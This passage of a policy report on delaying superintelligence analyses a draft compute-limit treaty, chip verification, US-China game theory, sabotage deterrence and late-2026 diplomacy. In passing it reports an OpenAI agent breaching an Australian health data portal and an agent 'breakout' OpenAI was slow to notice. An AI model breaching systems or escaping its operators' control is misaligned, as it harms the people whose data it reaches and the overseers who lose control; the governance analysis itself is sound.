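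Some delays end automatically. A leading company that slows down alone has to stop waiting once its competitors catch up, which is why Bostrom likes this kind of pause best. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and his proposed waiting period would expire unless an agency extended it. But a delay that ends automatically can end before anyone has made the model safe. With competitors only months behind, a company acting alone could not wait nearly as long as is often best under the break-even calculation.

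A law could end the pause on a set date unless legislators voted to extend it. If they were more worried about ending it too early, they could instead keep it in force until evaluators had confirmed specific safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's demand for a "broad scientific consensus" carries a much greater risk of making the prohibition permanent, because a few determined dissenters could keep it in place for decades.

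## How an international limit would be defined and checked

A country that stopped alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a developer in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, is therefore meant to cover the whole world. It is also specific enough for anyone to check whether its numbers are consistent.

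### The draft treaty

The draft has five main parts:

1. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Models that already exist may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.
2. Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must hand over the code and data beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.
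3. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Governments ban or supervise research that would make general-purpose models more capable, make them cheaper to train, or make the treaty harder to check.
5. A council runs the treaty. Its first members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. A technical body does the daily work.

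By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The draft also treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which avoids arguments about whether a particular system counts as superintelligent.

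### How the numbers fit

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. Sixteen of them therefore do

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At that speed, the largest group of chips that anyone may keep without monitoring needs about 18 days to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP. It needs about five years to reach 10²⁴, so it is hardly practical for a prohibited run. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which H100s do faster. They estimate about 7 days and two years, which leaves a smaller safety margin.

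Larger hidden groups would be much faster. The table uses the 40% assumption and compares the time these groups would need with the draft's schedule for finding them.

| Size of group, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 9.5 months | day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | year 2 |

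The authorities should find every group of chips, except the very largest, before it can finish a prohibited run. Under Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions, however, 1,000 chips could finish in only 12 days and 100 chips in 117, which leaves the authorities almost no time to spare. The draft is also inconsistent about the smallest groups. One article gives governments 120 days to register every group above the limit, but the expected timeline in an appendix runs until the second year.

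### How better algorithms erode the limit

A limit on FLOP restricts how much computation goes into a model, not how capable the model becomes. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If research continued at that pace after the treaty was signed, 16 chips would soon be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

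| Years after signing | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 7 days |

By the fifth year, the run would fall below 10²² FLOP and need no permission. If software efficiency doubles every nine months instead, as Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, the run would take about five years to fall below that level, rather than just over four. A single invention can also bring several years' worth of efficiency gains at once. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

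The technical body could keep lowering the limits. In an emergency, its head could lower them immediately for up to 30 days without the council's agreement. But each cut would mean searching for smaller groups of chips, and eventually for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. The treaty therefore cannot last long without its research ban.

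### Finding and tracking the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that inspectors would start with computing power because they can measure it and only a few companies have much of it. The biggest sites are also hard to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A site like that needs large power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

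To find smaller sites, governments would have to use sales records, interviews with the people who install servers and cooling, and sting operations against smugglers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, and sales records are most likely to miss those chips. Inspectors might also have to visit aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to hide a data centre's consumption.

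Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can count them and put up cameras to check that no one removes any. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that such inspections could begin immediately if governments let foreign inspectors in.

New chips are easier to follow because so few factories can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the memory they need. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They would also have to cover China's growing domestic chip industry. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

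All this applies to large data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political obstacles.

### Telling training from ordinary use

The treaty would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish chips running those models from chips training new ones. One difference is that chips communicate more during training, when thousands of them constantly send one another updates to the model's weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies the fast links between chips as an important place to check.

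Suppose inspectors limit each rack of chips to sending 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text. An update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours to send. A large training run normally needs many thousands of updates. Researchers have found ways to send fewer and smaller updates, however, so the limit would slow training but might not prevent it. The draft bans research on training methods that could work outside monitored sites.

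Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of a data centre's declared work and see whether they get the same results. If 1% of the declarations are false, the chance that 500 checks miss all of them is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

An operator who falsifies only one job in 10,000 would escape detection in the same 500 checks about 95% of the time. Inspectors would need far more checks, or a limit on how much computation one job can use. They would also need to know that the list of jobs is complete.

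Companies will not want a rival country's inspectors to read their code or their customers' messages. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes monitoring equipment that keeps confidential data inside the building. In principle, engineers could add it to existing chips with off-the-shelf parts, but guards and inspectors would have to make sure nobody wired it wrongly.

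The draft is most out of date on the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote that checking whether anyone is training a new AI is much easier than checking what people do with an existing one. In August 2025 they did not think this mattered much yet, because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up progress towards superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the models of 2026 do speed it up. A treaty signed now would have to control what the strongest existing models are used for, and Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more invasive checks.

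### Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

If someone reported a secret site, the council could order an inspection, and the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. The country under inspection would also have to approve the inspectors. Inspections would therefore be the weakest check on the two countries most able to cheat, although a veto would look suspicious and both countries could still use satellites and spies.

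AI researchers may be harder to hide than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. Inspectors could interview them and notice if many left for unexplained jobs. The treaty would void contracts that stop people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers trying a different approach to AI on ordinary computers might still escape notice.

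### What works today

| Method | What it can show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | where the largest data centres are | usable now |
| Sales records and factory inspections | where chips went | usable now, with access |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | whether declared chips stay there | usable now, with access |
| Measurements of power use and network traffic | whether chips are training a model | not mature |
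| Rerunning a sample of the work | whether an operator's declarations are true | not mature |
| Secure controls inside the chips | what chips are doing, without a visit | perhaps two to five years away |

In August 2026, IFP found that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical methods. It concluded that a reliable agreement made now would probably require either large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. The draft allows for this by requiring operators to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot adequately check. Until the technology improves, an agreement meant only to slow AI down could also stop much of its ordinary use.

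IFP wants the American government to help fund better tools. One suggestion is a contest in which teams make mock agreements about small groups of real chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. This seems like a sensible way to find weaknesses before a government relies on the tools.

### A limit that moves

*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for delaying superintelligence, starts with similar checks. In it, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, find existing chips and move them to data centres that both can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

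Unlike the draft treaty, Plan A lets companies continue to train more capable models. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. The public would also immediately see almost all algorithms, experiments and training runs under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, which is meant mainly to help governments and companies make better decisions. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that people could spot frightening developments and stop them. Scher and colleagues would forbid researchers to publish many of the same ideas.

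This difference affects how dangerous a secret site would be. The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The missing 1.5% would equal about 300,000 H100s, which could reach the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit in a little over two hours. If everyone else had stopped, a secret project of that size could soon have the most capable AI in the world.

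Under Plan A, the secret project would compete with legal projects that had far more chips and kept improving. The AI Futures Project calculates that even if the secret project copied their published algorithms, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The organization estimates that such a project would have less than a 10% chance of success in its scenario, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. One reader objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow America down even if the secret project failed. The objection is reasonable, but the agreement would slow China's legal projects too.

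The AI Futures Project's US-only proposal would need simpler checks. Companies would have to disclose how they used their chips to show that they spent no more than 5% of their computing power on making models more capable. IFP thinks domestic rules may be enforceable without new technology, because the government can take a company to court. A declared percentage would reveal much less between rival states. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only the total FLOP, or the share of chips used for training, would not be enough to catch covert development. Even if a company with a million H100s kept to the 5% limit, it could use 50,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours.

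### Breaking the treaty openly

A government could also expel the inspectors and start training. With a million H100s, it could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, in about 29 days. Other countries would know almost at once but would have less than a month to respond. Under the draft, they could impose sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centres.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the world's chips in place makes such a breakout faster. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because they are optimistic about monitoring and enforcement. Their optimism about monitoring is easier to share than their optimism about enforcement, because the draft cannot guarantee that governments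 would act within weeks.

### Research bans and ordinary science

The draft would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips and advances in chip manufacturing. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited category. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and say they would keep them as narrow as possible. They exempt work on specific uses such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, and expect little damage outside AI.

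They are probably too hopeful. A method that helps a hospital program learn from fewer scans might also help a language model learn from less text. Some of the processes used to manufacture AI chips are also used for phone chips, so restricting them could make better phones harder to develop. Alignment research could suffer as well, because a discovery about how models learn may also show how to train a more capable one. A research division would decide which work to prohibit and which to supervise, and its officials would have good reason to be cautious.

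The precedents are mixed. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, even when a private citizen discovers it. Whether this violates freedom of speech remains unsettled, partly because the government dropped the best-known case in 1979. The draft also cites America's old controls on encryption, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as an example of a failed restriction. A more encouraging case is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous genetic experiments.

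A research ban could still be useful if some research continued despite it. If the ban meant that the computation needed for a given ability fell by a third each year instead of by two thirds, a hundredfold fall would take over 11 years rather than about four. The treaty would still become less effective over time, but governments would have much longer to replace it.

### Powers open to abuse

To enforce the treaty, governments would keep track of where AI researchers work, place auditors in some organisations and examine training data that might include medical or banking records. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, international control and openness as safeguards. They argue that the present course is worse, because as few as one to ten people could control an aligned superintelligence, which might give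 them power that nobody could challenge.

Their comparison is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but less so to someone who thinks it is decades away and would see the surveillance as an immediate burden and the dictatorship as a distant possibility. The draft treaty could also do more to limit the powers it creates. The council can amend the treaty by itself, so at first two governments could change the rules for every other member. Only governments can use the treaty's dispute procedure, so a researcher whose work has been wrongly banned would have to rely on the courts at home, if those courts are free to help.

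## Whether rival states would agree to a limit

Before inspectors could check a limit, the United States and China would have to accept it, and each fears what the other would do with a lead. Some hope that a shared fear of superintelligence will overcome this rivalry. A simple game-theory model shows when it could, and why fear alone may not be enough.

### A game between two states

Two states must each decide whether to hold back from building superintelligence or race to build it. Each gets 6 points if both hold back and 4 if both race. A state that races alone gets 10 and leaves its rival with 0. If either state races, there is also a chance *p* of a catastrophe in which each state loses 20 points. The table uses these invented numbers to show what a state can expect from each choice.

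| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 0 − 20*p* |
| Race | 10 − 20*p* | 4 − 20*p* |

If the rival races, racing too is always better by 4 points, because the danger is there anyway. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when

10 − 20*p* > 6

which means when *p* is below 0.2.

When the danger is below 0.2, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race. Both would prefer that neither raced, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At a danger of 0.1, for example, each gets 2 points instead of the 6 it would get if neither raced.

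When the danger is above 20%, a state does best by holding back if its rival does too. But if each expects the other to race, both will, and neither would gain by stopping alone. At a danger of 50%, two racing states each have an expected payoff of −6, while a state that stopped alone would get −10. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

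How much trust does a state need? Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. If it does, holding back gains a state 20*p* − 4 points compared with racing, and if it doesn't, holding back loses 4. On average, holding back is better when

*p* × *q* > 0.2

A government that puts the danger of superintelligence at 25% will hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. If it puts the danger at 50%, it must be more than 40% sure. Two governments can therefore both believe superintelligence is very dangerous and still race to build it, because neither is sure enough that the other will hold back.

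A single sceptical state is also enough to prevent an agreement. If China put the danger at 10%, it would race whatever the United States did, and the United States would then race even if it put the danger at 50%.

Inspections can help with both problems. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability *d*, early enough for the other state to start racing too. A cheater can then expect 10 − 6*d* − 20*p*. If the danger is 10%, cheating is worse than complying once *d* is above a third. If there is no danger, *d* must be above two thirds. So in this game, fairly unreliable inspections could support an agreement between governments that disagree about the danger. Catching the cheater early enough is the hard part, since a state that openly broke the draft treaty could finish a very large training run in about a month.

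The results depend heavily on the invented numbers. If a catastrophe took away 200 points instead of 20, racing would no longer always be the better choice once the danger reached 2%, rather than 20%. The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

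Real states can also choose repeatedly. Each can slow down a little and see whether the other follows, which makes cooperation easier when both can see what is happening. But cooperation is harder because companies do most of the racing, more than two countries may be able to join in, and the two leaders are not in equal positions. A limit that seems fair to the country in front may seem to the other to commit it to staying behind.

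### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain each other without a treaty, through a counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state has good reason to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence, because a rival that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone else. They therefore expect each state to threaten to wreck such projects, and expect that threat to deter rivals from starting them.

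The threats form a ladder:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, for example by tampering with the data.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

In the game, sabotage reduces the reward for racing alone. If a successful attack leaves the racer with nothing, a 40% chance of one is enough to remove the incentive to race alone, even when *p* is zero.

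Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would be very hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because nobody could check that the other side had stopped. They also fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk of losing control above 10%, much as some people said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The threshold of 0.2 in the game is about 67,000 times higher.

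The threat of sabotage needs no signed agreement, and it works even against a government that thinks the danger is a hoax. But it may not stay stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. This worry is more pressing than it was in 2025, because Claude wrote proofs of software security in 2026, and the same methods could protect a data centre's software.

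States may also disagree about when someone has broken the limit. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but recursive self-improvement could begin on chips that were used to serve customers the day before. A rival might strike too late, or bomb a company that was only serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce this risk by making the escalation ladder clear in advance, placing data centres far from cities and accepting inspections.

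Secret sabotage is also hard to distinguish from an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. A government could therefore mistake its own engineers' error for a foreign attack. An attack on training data might also produce the outcome everyone wants to avoid, a capable model with worse goals.

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, already described relations between the AI superpowers. If so, it has not discouraged companies from training far more capable models since then. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that no state has yet openly sought dominance, but by the time one does, it may be too late to find out whether the threat works.

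Their plan has more in common with the draft treaty than their criticism of moratoriums suggests. Both include inspections, and both allow attacks on data centres as a last resort. The treaty at least specifies in advance what would count as a violation.

### What made arms control checkable

Nuclear arms control worked best where the parties could count large objects from a distance. The first Soviet-American agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, limited launchers rather than warheads, because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction but not the inside of a missile. The treaty on missile defences signed the same day could be checked because the defences needed enormous radars that took years to build. To stop other countries from building bombs, inspectors measure how much uranium and plutonium enters and leaves declared plants. Both materials are hard to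 make, and a bomb needs several kilograms.

A limit on biological weapons is hard to verify because there is almost nothing to count. A fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a small sample can become a large stock within weeks. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons completely but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Other countries later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheaters and expose companies' secrets.

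For arms control, AI currently resembles both nuclear and biological weapons. Huge training runs are like missile silos, because they need chips from a few factories and power that satellites can detect. Research on algorithms is more like biology, since the same discovery can serve a hospital or a superintelligence project and may fit on a laptop. As better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs, AI will become more like the biological case. States therefore have a strong reason to negotiate early, while dangerous models still need training runs large enough to count.

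### Diplomacy in December 2026

American and Chinese officials are now talking about AI, but not about limiting it. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, often called a hotline, and to continue a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of the trade talks. They had held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, and another was due by the end of November.

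The two sides use different names for their subject. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed at the summit to use the term "super intelligence", but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the announcement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

A hotline could be useful. Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese hospital, Beijing might reasonably take it for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports,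 so its government might not learn of an incident it needed to warn China about. Even with such a law, companies could report only the incidents they had found, and OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' breakout in July.

Bessent said in November that the dialogue would also cover ways of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has suggested that later talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. These are sensible subjects for rivals, because neither country gains if terrorists get such weapons. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that public statements still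 did not specify who would staff the hotline or what would follow an alert.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. Nobody has defined a "major" operation, and satellites cannot show whether an officer read a machine's recommendation before approving it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations if the limits are unclear. The promise may still make officers more careful, but it gives neither side much assurance.

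### Chips and trust

While these talks went on, the United States tightened its controls on chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that China can buy. It is not the company's best, and selling it to China requires a licence. On November 16 the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. He says American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

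Chip controls could help or hinder an agreement. They might give the United States enough of a lead to slow down without being overtaken, and Washington could offer to relax them in exchange for inspections. But Bessent also says that China has ordered few H200s because it wants to develop its own chips, so permission to buy more may be a weak offer. Asia Times (2026) reports that commentators in China expect further controls to make the country more self-sufficient. Foreign inspectors would find a separate Chinese chip supply harder to track.

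### What Chinese officials and scientists want

China's government has not endorsed slowing down. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation is understandable because Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety, and he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

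The Chinese government does take loss of control seriously, though. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that an updated safety framework from the country's internet regulator calls for monitoring whether AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither statement commits China to a limit, but accepting one would be easier for a government that publicly acknowledges the danger than for one that calls it a hoax.

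Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that it is better to slow down and lay a solid foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible situation. In the interview, excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he also says that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development, and asks for an effective international institution to coordinate governance. China Daily adds that the views are not necessarily its own. Publication in the state press shows that Chinese scientists can argue openly for caution, but not that the leadership agrees with them.

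Zeng also doubts that training on human feedback will make superintelligence safe, and hopes instead that AI can develop its own empathy and moral intuition. Many Western researchers would find a superintelligence with its own morality more worrying than one that accepts correction. Two countries could therefore agree to wait until superintelligence was safe and then disagree about whether it was.

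### Wider agreements

China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The White House has already rejected global control. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "globalist regulation", according to VOA. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These remarks are consistent if he wants each country to write its own rules. That approach would allow a hotline, but probably not a treaty with inspectors.

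Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement can still help its signatories develop common habits, but it does little to reassure the United States or China, the two countries whose race matters most.

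### What each view asks of diplomacy

Prohibition asks for the most, because a superintelligence built anywhere would defeat its purpose. It needs a binding limit that covers every country able to build one. This makes assurance much harder to get. Suppose five other states could each build superintelligence, and each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the rest. The chance that all five do is

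0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

If the rule from the two-state game is a rough guide, a government would hold back only if it put the danger above 34%. With a single rival it trusted equally, the threshold would be 22%. Supporters of prohibition therefore need very good inspections or very worried governments, and preferably both.

Pacing can begin with fewer countries because only the leaders set the pace, but those leaders need to be nearly even. A country far ahead has little reason to bargain, and a country behind won't accept a limit that keeps it there. The Soviet Union and the United States began talks on long-range missiles in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. American chip policy aims to prevent a rival from catching up in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He also thinks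 the results of the September summit may be near the most that current relations allow.

Supporters of pacing could try to avoid this problem by limiting how fast each country advances rather than how far. America and China might agree, for example, to wait 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. China would still be behind, but it could keep improving and would no longer have to fear that automated research in America would suddenly make it impossible to catch up.

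Governing present-day AI first requires much less cooperation between states. A country can regulate hiring programs or medical tools within its own borders without trusting other countries. Shared testing standards and incident reports make this regulation more effective, even if some countries don't take part. The full-speed view requires the least cooperation, mainly that other governments not impose limits, though its supporters can also want a hotline.

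### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. The nuclear precedent seems encouraging at first. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and less than two months later signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. They signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and agreed to the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972.

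But the test ban also shows how a small agreement can replace a larger one. The two sides could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty did not ban them. Once fallout no longer frightened the public, governments had less reason to negotiate a full ban. They went on testing underground for decades, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until the 1980s. The Biological Weapons Convention was arguably worse, because it let people believe a treaty had solved the problem while the Soviet biological weapons programme grew.

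The AI hotline's value will depend mostly on what the two governments build to use it. If they only exchange telephone numbers, politicians can cite it as proof that they have dealt with the danger, and neither side will learn anything about what the other is training. If they hire investigators and require companies to report incidents, those investigators could later help check whether a limit is being followed. Joint work on testing would be even more useful, since any agreement that lets AI advance in steps requires both countries to believe the same test results.

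However, incident reports do not show whether a country is racing, so even an excellent hotline would do little to raise *q*. To raise it, the governments would have to start sharing information they would rather hide, such as how many advanced chips they have and where those chips are. A trial exchange covering a few data centres would risk little and give inspectors practice, but neither government has publicly offered one.

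The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to get from a hotline to limits on their missiles. States may have less time than that to agree on limits for superintelligence, and the next agreement may have to come from the present leaders, including Trump, whose term ends in January 2029.
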